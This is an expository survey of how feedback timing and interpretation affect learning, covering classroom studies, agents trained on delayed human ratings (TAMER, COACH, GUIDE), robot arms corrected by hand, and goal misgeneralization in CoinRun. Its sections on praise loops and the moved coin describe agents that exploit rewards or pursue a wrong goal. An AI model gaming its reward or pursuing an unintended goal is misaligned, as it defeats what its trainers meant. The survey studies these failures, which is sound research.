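The delay before a test is different from the delay before feedback. In Corral and Carpenter's experiments, every student who judged examples got feedback immediately after each judgment, so the results don't show whether the benefit of an explanation would last longer if it came later, as the spacing effect might suggest.

Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen tested for an interaction between feedback timing and the kind of learning. Delayed feedback was associated with smaller effects overall. There were signs that immediate feedback was better for simple learning and delayed feedback for higher-order learning, but the interaction was not significant. This pattern would matter for explanations, which also seem to help most with higher-order learning, but the evidence is too weak to support a recommendation.

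An earlier experiment at a Dutch higher-education institute varied both the timing and the content of feedback. Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, randomly assigned students to get immediate explanations, delayed explanations or delayed right-or-wrong marks. Both kinds of explanation included the correct answer. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of timing, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of content. But no group got immediate right-or-wrong marks, so the experiment could not show whether the best timing depends on the content.

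The reading studies are still the main evidence that the best time for feedback depends on what kind it is. They suggest that someone teaching from a text should save explanations for the end, and that if she has to interrupt, saying whether an answer is right will probably help as much as explaining it. Feedback during the text and feedback at the end both count as immediate, so this advice is only about interruption and doesn't apply to delays of days. For those longer delays, *ManyClasses 1* found almost no average effect of timing, and none of these studies gives good reason to think that explanations are an exception.

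## Ratings given seconds after an agent acts

When a person watches a machine and rates it live by pressing "good" or "bad", the delay before each rating makes it harder to tell which action the rating refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual lag at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have chosen between 6 and 24 more actions by the time a rating arrived.

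### Which action a rating refers to

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces TAMER, a method for learning from such ratings alone. The program builds a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the rating a person would give action a in situation s. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. When a rating arrives, the program adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error. If no rating comes, the model stays the same, since the person may have looked away or stopped training.

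Most reinforcement learning programs are designed to maximize the sum of their future rewards. TAMER uses only the rating for the next action, because Knox and Stone assume that a person who rates an action has already considered its consequences.

If the agent acts slowly, each rating clearly belongs to one action. For faster tasks, TAMER needs an assumption about human delays, in the form of a probability density f(x) over the number of seconds x between an action and its rating. Knox and Stone set f(x) to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react faster than that. They then number the steps backwards from the moment of the rating, so that step 1 is the latest. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the rating, its share of the credit or blame is

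cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ (with t₀ = 0)

Each step's share is the probability that the person was reacting to something in that step, and the shares add up to 1. The program predicts the rating as an average of Ĥ over the recent steps, weighted by their shares. The shares also determine how strongly each step affects the correction to the model.

Suppose a robot chooses a new action every half second. It drives forward at 0 seconds, turns towards a wall at 0.5 seconds and turns away again at 1.0 seconds. The person watching presses "bad" in response to the turn towards the wall, but does so 0.9 seconds after it began, when the robot is already turning away. The table shows how much of the "bad" rating the program assigns to each action if it ignores the lag, and if it assumes that all delays within a certain range are equally likely.

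| Action | Seconds before the rating | Lag ignored | Delays of 0.2 to 1.2 s | Delays of 0.2 to 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives forward | 1.4 to 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Turns towards the wall | 0.9 to 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Turns away | 0.4 to 0 | 100% | 20% | 50% |

A program that ignores the lag penalizes the robot for correcting its own mistake. With the wider range of delays, the real mistake gets the largest share of the blame, but half still goes to harmless actions. Further ratings can correct some of these errors, for example if driving forward earns praise at other times. But the robot usually turns away from a wall after turning towards one, so turning away will often get some of the blame for turning towards it.

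Knox and Stone used the narrower range for Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and the program acts about every 0.15 seconds. Nineteen people trained agents on it. On average, their agents did better at first than two versions of a standard program that learned from the game's own reward, but the better version caught up after about five attempts. In Tetris, where the program acted less than once a second and needed no such shares, nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

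*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from images of the screen. The original method learned nothing useful from these images in the time available. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, Deep TAMER agents played better than the people who had trained them, so people can evidently judge some behaviour that they could not produce themselves.

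Researchers agree much less on which delays to assume. The experiments in *Deep TAMER* used one distribution that treated all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely, and another that put most of its weight on delays under a second. In the example of the robot and the wall, the first distribution would give any single action at most about 13% of the blame. Another survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), describes the best choice as unclear and largely unexplored.

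### Praise that depends on current behaviour

A program can match every rating to the right action and still misinterpret what the rating means. TAMER assumes that a person's rating depends on the situation and the action, not on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third it behaved acceptably for every group.

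In the third round, every group saw the dog take the same first step, but they rated it differently depending on how the dog had performed before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was 9.8 among people who had seen the dog perform badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it perform acceptably, and −10.8 among those who had seen it perform well. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly just because they get tired. Tiredness would not explain why the same step received a positive average rating in one group and negative ones in the others.

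MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose turning left at a junction is worth 10 points and turning right is worth 4. An agent that turns left 10% of the time averages 4.6 points, so a left turn has an advantage of 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 and earns strong praise. Once the agent turns left 90% of the time, the advantage is only 0.6. When it always turns left, the advantage is zero and the person has no reason to say anything.

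A program that treats these ratings as a fixed reward will estimate that left turns have lost nearly all their value, although the person's goal has not changed. TAMER avoids part of this problem because it ignores silence, but weak praise can still mislead it. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot meant to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They first trained it to stay with many rapid rewards, which the program added together, and then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed. They gave it a single small reward for this, which lowered the predicted rating for staying below that for moving, so the robot drove forward.

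Their own method, COACH, uses each rating to make recent actions more or less likely. Even faint praise makes an action more likely, and silence changes nothing. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applies each rating to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and with decreasing weight to the actions before that. For ordinary ratings, the weight halves about every 0.45 seconds further back. For a special, larger reward, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, which let the trainer reinforce a whole sequence of actions at once.

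The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget what it had learned earlier. But one of the researchers did all the training and used strategies that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to the game Minecraft, where agents learned from raw images.

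The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. If a dog always takes the acceptable route, taking it again is no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of that step is zero. Yet people rated that step −18.3. They seem to have expected the dog to improve, and to have punished it for not improving.

### Loops made of praise

Praise causes reward-maximizing programs a different problem, which does not depend on lag. Suppose a dog has to take four steps along a path to reach a house. Its owner gives it one point for each step forward and takes away half a point for each step back. Walking straight home earns four points. If the dog steps back and then forward again three times along the way, it earns 5.5. With no time limit, it earns the most by never going home. The owner meant each point as "that was the right step", but a program that maximizes points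 will try to collect as many as it can.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people create such loops. In their first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by virtual dogs on a small grid, where the dogs had to avoid a garden. Ratings ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked participants which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile overall. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. One six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned an average of 1.20 points.

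The participants made different mistakes. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, while another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner like TAMER does not add up future praise, so it would escape the loops caused by the first group's ratings. It might still wander back and forth with the second group's ratings, because steps in both directions earn praise.

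These people were rating isolated steps by different dogs, and might have stopped giving too much reward once a single dog had learned the task. Ho and colleagues therefore showed 37 people one dog that improved over several days. The six-step loop still earned 0.67 points at the end. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The loop then earned 0.19 points, which was not reliably different from zero. Praise for the correct steps had fallen but was still clearly positive. COACH's formula again predicts this only in part, because it gives zero for an action that the dog always takes.

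In the last set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their ratings. Some programs maximized reward, while others used a version of Bayes' rule to treat ratings as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted. In the first experiment, 180 people taught one program each. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated ratings as evidence consistently went into the house. The teachers did not reduce their praise when a program exploited it.

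When Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher that gave a large reward only for reaching the house and punished wrong moves, all of the reward-maximizing programs learned the task. Real teachers could have done the same, but most people seem to prefer commenting on each step. Prompt praise for individual steps therefore helps a program that treats it as a comment, but can trap one that treats it as a reward.

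### Continuous ratings

A more recent system, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), does add people's ratings to a reward and maximize the total. Fifty people rated agents continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, for ten minutes per task. The tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions then replaced them for another ten minutes of training.

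In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning program without human ratings. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an updated version of Deep TAMER. But GUIDE had the game's own reward as well as human ratings, while Deep TAMER had only the ratings, so GUIDE's advantage over Deep TAMER cannot be attributed to better handling of delays.

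The game's reward may also explain why GUIDE avoided the loops that Ho and colleagues found. In the maze tasks, the agent lost one point for each step and gained ten for finding the target. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes the human ratings as running from −1 to 1. If GUIDE simply added the ratings to the game's points, even constant praise could only cancel the penalty for each step, so a loop could never gain points overall.

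GUIDE handles lag by shifting all ratings back by a fixed amount, two seconds for bowling and one second for the maze tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after trying the system themselves, and used them for every trainer. They argue that the lag is roughly constant when people rate without interruption. However, people with faster reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents, and the researchers suggest that these people's ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. The system recorded about two ratings a second, so if someone reacts half a second more slowly than the fixed shift allows for, GUIDE matches each of her ratings to the wrong moment.

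Estimating each person's lag might help, but GUIDE does not do so. Zhu and colleagues studied takeovers of a simulated car rather than ratings, and asked supervisors how late they had been. When a rougher guess replaced those answers, failures on the highway rose from 34% to 58% of drives.

Ji and Chen reanalysed the ratings from GUIDE to deal with raters' changing standards. They found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suspect that people praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. That would fit the dog experiment, but the evidence is mainly plots and examples of similar behaviour, and tiredness or inattention could produce the same inconsistency.

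Their method compares ratings only if they fall within the same five-second window. If a rating is roughly the quality of the behaviour minus the person's current standard, and that standard barely changes in five seconds, subtracting one rating from another removes the standard. Each window holds ten ratings, which gives 45 comparisons. The method treats two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons, much as engineers do with comparisons of language model answers.

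With the 15 trainers who scored best on tests of skills such as mental rotation, agents trained on these comparisons outperformed agents trained on GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three tasks. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports their view that ratings from different times are hard to compare. With all 50 trainers, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure task. A version in which the 50 people's reward models voted on each comparison did best overall, and in both maze tasks it beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. Voting can average out one person's lapses and quirks, but it would not remove an error that all the trainers share, such as a lag longer than GUIDE assumes.

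## Correcting a robot arm by hand

Pushing a robot arm gives it more to learn from than pressing "good" or "bad". The person's reaction time delays both, but a push also has a direction and a force, and it moves the arm towards where the person wants it. It does not show how much of the robot's objective the person wants to change, or whether they are about to push again.

Most robots that work beside people don't learn from being pushed. The arm gives way like a spring, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the objective, so the robot can replan the rest of its motion. Bajcsy, Losey and two others published the core of this method in 2017.

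### From one push to a new objective

The robot scores a path ξ by its features, such as how low it keeps the cup and how far it stays from a laptop:

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the path ξ, and θ lists the weights. The reward is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. The robot has access to the features but not the weights the person has in mind, so it plans its path with an estimate of the weights, θ̂.

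A push touches the arm at one point, and the robot has to guess the whole path that the person would have preferred. It bends its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed and moving neighbouring points along with the one she touched. The method then treats the bent path ξ_H as her choice. As in the general model of Jeon, Milli and Dragan, she is exponentially more likely to choose a path the more reward it brings under her own weights. A penalty for large changes reflects the effort of pushing. An exact calculation would compare ξ_H with every other possible path, which takes too long while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues approximate it:

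P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp[R(ξ_H; θ) − R(ξ_R; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²]

For the prior, they assume a bell curve around the current estimate θ̂, with variance α. After they apply Bayes' rule and take the logarithm, two terms depend on θ:

θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / (2α)

The first term is larger for weights that favour the pushed path over the planned one. The second keeps the weights close to the old estimate. Their sum is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives the update:

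θ_new = θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If the pushed path has more of a feature than the planned path, that feature's weight rises by α times the difference. The rule has no term for when the push came, so an early push and a late one count equally if they change the features by the same amount, though the early one leaves more of the current motion to improve.

Changing the weights reduces the number of corrections a robot needs. In a simulation where the arm had to avoid a laptop, a robot that only bent its path needed repeated pushes, while a robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop unaided after four pushes. A new weight also applies elsewhere in the task, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

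Ten people tried the method on a real arm that carried a cup. They corrected one fault in each of three tasks: tilting the cup, carrying it too high, and passing over a laptop. They used less force and pushed for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other, but did not find it more predictable. These results support learning during a motion over not learning at all, but the study did not test whether learning immediately works better than learning from the same pushes afterwards.

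### When a push changes too much

Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm down to make it carry the cup lower, but the push also moves the arm towards a laptop. The table shows what the robot learns with α = 1. Both features run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a lower cup or a greater distance from the laptop.

| | Low cup | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on the planned path | 0.3 | 0.8 |
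| Feature on the pushed path | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Weight before the push | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating both | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weight after updating only one | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With the full update, the robot correctly learns to keep the cup low but also learns to put less weight on avoiding the laptop. Because of this overcorrection, its next plan may pass closer to the laptop. The person then has to push the arm away, perhaps raising the cup again.

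Losey and colleagues tried to prevent this by assuming that each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot updates the weight of the feature that changed most, here the height of the cup, and leaves the other weights unchanged. The person can still correct a different feature with her next push.

The rule fails if the accidental change is the larger one. If she had lowered the cup by only 0.2 and moved it 0.3 nearer to the laptop, the robot would have wrongly cut the laptop's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and learned nothing about height. The full update would have made the same cut, but it would also have raised the weight on height from 0.2 to 0.4.

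The two rules did equally well when a simulated person pushed perfectly. When that person also tended to pull the arm towards her body by accident, she had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule.

Twelve people then used both rules on a real arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high but at the right angle, so only one weight was wrong. In the other, it also tilted the cup, so two were wrong. The researchers showed everyone the path they should teach and explained how each rule worked. They measured how closely the final weights matched the intended ones, how often a weight moved in the wrong direction, and how hard and how long people pushed.

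When two weights were wrong, the one-feature rule brought the final weights closer to the intended ones. The overall match to the intended weights did not differ significantly when only the height was wrong. In that task, the robot preserved the cup's angle better under the one-feature rule but learned the right height less well. In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported undoing fewer mistakes.

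The rule was built for one feature but did better when two needed correcting. Losey and colleagues suggest that it helps more when the teaching task is harder. Pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it would have taught the robot nothing about height, which may explain the poorer result for that feature, but the study did not test this.

The benefit was also limited to what the robot learned. With both rules, the paths the robot followed were about equally good overall, and people pushed about as hard and for about as long. Eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and all of them knew which rule they were using, so untrained users might benefit less.

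### Corrections that the robot's model cannot explain

Both rules assume that the person cares about something the robot tracks. If she turns a tilted cup upright and the robot tracks only height, it will treat any accidental change in height as the purpose of her push. The one-feature rule can't prevent this, because tilt is not among the features the robot can choose from.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for the robot to estimate whether it can explain a push at all. It compares the actual push, u, with the smallest push that would have changed the tracked features by the same amount, u\*:

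β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty for effort. A high β̂ means the person changed the tracked features efficiently, so she probably meant to change them.

Suppose the robot tracks only height, and a person pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 1 sideways. Her squared force is 10, and a push straight down would have needed 9, so the difference is 1. If she instead pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, her squared force is 25 and the difference is 16, which makes β̂ 16 times lower. The second push was probably meant to correct something other than height.

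To turn β̂ into a probability, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a given aspect of the robot's motion once each, then calculated β̂ with and without that aspect in the robot's model. The robot uses these results to estimate the probability p that a new push is about something it tracks, and scales its update accordingly:

θ_new = θ̂ + α · p · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If p is 1, this is the original rule. If p is 0, the robot gives way to the push but leaves its objective unchanged.

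Another 12 people tested the method by correcting the height or angle of a cup, with robots that did or did not track the feature being corrected. When the robot did not track it, estimating p brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one than always learning in full from corrections. When the robot did track it, the two methods did equally well. People also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated p, but they did not feel that it understood the task any better.

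That last result is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the person wanted. An earlier version of the work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), calls the method a first step and says that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature. The method also can't distinguish a push about an unknown feature from a clumsy push about a known one, since both look inefficient.

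The robot can also infer the wrong objective with high confidence. In a related experiment, 12 people guided the arm through a whole motion while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, but it had one for distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered.

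All of those people had demonstrated what the researchers asked for. A robot that acted on its conclusion would avoid laptops and might carry hot coffee close to people when no laptop was nearby, which would be goal misgeneralization. Other paths from the same starting position passed near the laptop, and including them lowered the robot's confidence. Varied corrections can therefore expose a mistake that more corrections of the same kind would not. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse with more flexible models, because these can nearly always fit some objective to a single correction.

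### Waiting for more pushes

Sometimes a person can't correct a robot without causing a side effect she doesn't want. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes or stretches the bag, so she then has to move the second arm to restore its shape.

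A robot that learns from each push separately will take the first one as a sign that the person correcting it does not mind a squashed bag. It could wait until she has finished and learn only from the final path, but then it could not use her corrections during the current task. The final path may also not reflect what she wants, because the bag may still be out of shape along parts of it.

Li and colleagues' method updates the robot's estimate after each push but judges all the pushes so far together. For a candidate objective θ, it scores a sequence of K pushes as follows:

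D(θ) = Σ a^(K−i) R(ξᵢ; θ) − γ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²

Here ξᵢ is the path after push i, uᵢ is the push itself, and both sums run over all K pushes. The factor a gives earlier paths less weight, and γ sets the cost of effort. The method then compares this score with D\*(θ), the best score that any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under the same objective:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp[D(θ) − D\*(θ)]

Suppose the person wants the bag to keep its shape. Since she can push only one arm at a time, even the best sequence squeezes the bag for a moment, which lowers D\* as well as D. The squeeze is therefore only weak evidence against the true objective. If she squeezed the bag for no reason, D would fall while D\* stayed the same.

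In the experiment, nine people corrected the two arms in five episodes each. The researchers told them which objective to teach, and each method had to identify it among three candidates.

| Method | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Whole sequence | 82% |

Learning from each push separately was no better than guessing, which would give 33%. With that method, the probability of the right objective sometimes started high and fell as more pushes came in, because the robot misread each push in much the same way.

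Waiting does less harm when the person can fix everything. Fifteen people also corrected simulated robots in a web browser. They could correct a single robot's path almost perfectly, so the final path identified the objective about as well as the whole sequence did. The final path did much worse for a team of two robots that had to keep their distance from each other.

These results are good evidence for judging pushes together, but the test was easier than a real household would be. The robot had to compare only three objectives, and Li and colleagues calculated D\* for each in advance, which would take much longer with many more candidates. The three methods also worked from the same recorded pushes, so the results do not show how people would react to a robot that acted on a wrong estimate. They might notice the mistake and correct it. Li and colleagues also did not test the one-feature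 rule, under which the robot might have dismissed the squeeze as an accident.

### What the moment of a push reveals

All of these methods learn from the push but not from when the person chose to make it. Letting the robot continue until then may also be evidence of what the person wants.

The main data on this question come from an experiment in which people supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 60 participants. Two analyses from 2026 cite this experiment as their source but report 120 participants. The larger data set contains 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

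The robot followed preset paths and was not learning. Participants believed that it was learning and that they would earn more if it placed more shapes correctly, but everyone received the full bonus.

This set-up may have encouraged people to wait. They could earn money for correct placements, so a push just before the robot let go of a shape was worth as much as an early one. After each push, the robot went to the nearest hole, which made late corrections easy. People who pushed early also never saw the robot improve from their corrections. They might have stepped in at different times if the robot had actually learned from them.

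In the first of the 2026 analyses, Wang and colleagues used the timing of a push to infer which location the person had in mind. They trained a neural network on seven measures of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for a given location. For each candidate location, the network predicts when a person would step in if that location were the goal. A location then becomes more probable if the person's actual timing was likely under that prediction. For example, if someone grabs the arm while it is heading straight for one hole, that hole is probably not the goal.

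A second model estimates the goal from the place where the person grips the arm and the direction in which she first moves it. The combined estimate multiplies the two, with more weight on timing:

P(goal | time, grip) ∝ P(time | goal)^0.8 × P(grip | goal)^0.2

Combining timing and grip worked better than using either alone until the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the path. The combination then did worse than grip alone. One likely reason is the fixed weight of 0.8 on timing, which Wang and colleagues chose using corrections from the first 80% of the path. Late in the motion, people grip the arm close to the goal, so the grip is already a good guide, but timing still dominates the estimate. Reducing the weight on timing towards the end of the path might have avoided the problem, though the paper does not test this.

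Timing also did not improve the robot's estimate of the goal once that estimate included where the person had let go of the arm, because people in this task usually released it very close to the goal. The practical use of timing is therefore in the short period between grip and release, when a robot that predicted the goal could start to help. Wang and colleagues suggest that timing might add more in tasks where the release point is a weaker clue to the goal.

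A network given all seven measures predicted people's interventions better than one given efficiency alone, especially when the data included late corrections. Many methods assume that people intervene because a robot's path has become inefficient, but people seem to respond to several aspects of the motion, including how it has developed up to that point.

### Behaviour before the push

In the second 2026 analysis, Wang and Fitzgerald looked more closely at what the robot was doing before each intervention. They used the 876 corrections from the first nine-tenths of the path. These were about a quarter of the 3,585, which suggests that most people waited until the last tenth.

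As the opening section reported, for behaviour after the intervention, point-by-point comparisons located the goal far better than whole-path ones (a mismatch of 0.073 against 0.703). The whole-path figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval of ±0.35 compared with ±0.05, but the gap is far too large for that uncertainty to explain. A single whole-path comparison can establish that the correction was better on average, but not where along the path.

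Wang and Fitzgerald compared two assumptions about how a person judges a robot's behaviour before she intervenes. In the first, she thinks the behaviour gets steadily worse until she steps in. In the second, she thinks it improves up to some point and then gets worse. Each assumption produces comparisons between successive moments, such as "the arm's position now is worse than its position a moment ago", and the model learns a score that fits them.

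The assumption of steady decline worked better. Without information about how the person moved the arm, it gave a mismatch of 0.159 for the goal, compared with 0.239 for a rise followed by a fall. It also best predicted how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for a model that had learned only from point-by-point comparisons after the intervention.

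Wang and Fitzgerald checked whether the order of events mattered by shuffling the scores leading up to each intervention. Forecasts got worse for five of the six models. The exception was the model trained on point-by-point comparisons after the intervention, which had never learned from the order of earlier events. Combining behaviour from before and after the push worked well for both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. But it was not significantly better at finding the goal than the point-by-point comparisons alone.

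The forecasts would be harder to make in practice. The model received the true goal, which a robot in use would not have. It also saw only attempts in which someone eventually stepped in, so it had to predict when someone would intervene but not whether anyone would. No robot used the forecasts, so it is unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### The robot's reputation

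A person's decision to step in also depends on what she expects of the robot. In the 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues made some robots plan the right placement in 75% of attempts and others in 25%. People corrected the more capable robot earlier, though the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the robot took short, efficient paths, people first corrected the capable one after 13.5 seconds on average, with 14% of its path left, and the weaker one after 14.3 seconds, with 5% left. The gap was slightly larger when the robot's movement made its destination obvious early.

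Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a weaker one the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, MacGlashan and colleagues found that people rated the same step by a virtual dog differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. The reported p-values make Wang and colleagues' evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. There were only ten people in each combination of competence and style of movement.

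The paper also reports that people missed 11% of the corrections they should have made with the weaker robot and 3% with the capable one, but the 11% does not fit its other results. Without correction, the weaker robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11% of those failures, they missed about five, and roughly a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures, whereas the paper puts that share at 4%. The numbers would fit if the paper had swapped the two measures, in which case people missed 7% of failures with the capable robot and 4% with the weaker one. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence for methods that treat silence as approval, because it doesn't reliably show which robot's uncorrected behaviour deserves more trust.

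The timing result does not depend on those rates, and it makes a goal harder to infer from when a person pushes the arm. None of the seven measures in the 2026 timing model describes how well the robot performed in earlier attempts, so an early push could mean either that the robot was heading for the wrong place or that the person had come to expect better of it. The shift in timing was about a second, roughly the average error of Wang and Fitzgerald's best forecasts.

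## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Bobu and colleagues' robot was meant to learn to keep coffee away from people but learned to avoid a laptop, because some of the demonstrations showed both. In a video game, researchers can control how often two such goals require different actions, and so measure how much feedback an agent needs from those situations to learn the intended goal. Most of the agents in these experiments learned from the game's score instead of a person's judgments. The score was always correct and came as soon as the agent earned it, so wrong or slow feedback cannot explain their mistakes.

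### Approvals that fit two goals

Suppose a game character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin, which always lies at the far right. A person watches a program play and approves whenever it gets there. She wants it to reach the coin, but her approval would also make sense if she wanted it to go right. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

odds after feedback = odds before × P(feedback | "reach the coin") / P(feedback | "go right")

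On an ordinary level, an agent that runs to the far right also gets the coin, which satisfies both goals. If a person with either goal would approve 95% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds between the goals by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. Even a thousand approvals would leave the odds unchanged, however promptly they came. An explanation such as "good, you got the coin" could help a learner tell the goals apart, but only if the learner can use the words.

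Suppose the coin lies in the middle of a level, the program runs past it, and the person objects. If someone who wants the coin would object 95% of the time and someone who wants the program to go right would object only 5% of the time, the fraction is 95/5, or 19. The table shows the probability of "reach the coin" after several such objections, for a learner that starts undecided and for one that starts strongly favouring "go right", perhaps because that goal is simpler.

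| Objections on levels with a moved coin | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None, after any number of ordinary approvals | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 16% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98.6% |

Timing within the level also matters. Going right serves both goals until the character reaches the coin, so praise in the first few seconds is as ambiguous as before. The goals require different actions only once the character has to jump for the coin or turn back. An objection at that moment is informative, and so is a judgment of the whole level, because it covers that moment.

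### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The game generated new levels automatically, with different obstacles and enemies, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

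The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The variety in the training levels had not helped, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

The agent missed the coin far less often when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins, and less often still when the share was larger. The game, the reward and the learning method stayed the same, so the improvement is strong evidence that the original agent failed because its training levels were ambiguous.

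"Go right" was one of at least two wrong goals that fitted the training levels. One part of the agent chose actions, and another, called the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was higher just before the wall than beyond it. From the same feedback, the part that chose actions had learned something like "go right", while the critic had learned something like "get to the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. That description fits what the critic learned better than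 what the agent did.

The agent may not have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent reached it more often than that, even without any moved coins in training. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a standard agent may get a small advantage of this kind from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The same work describes an agent that continued learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information, and then pursued the right goal. Such levels can show that two goals no longer coincide, but without rewards they can't show which one is intended, so assumptions in the learning method must have determined that choice.

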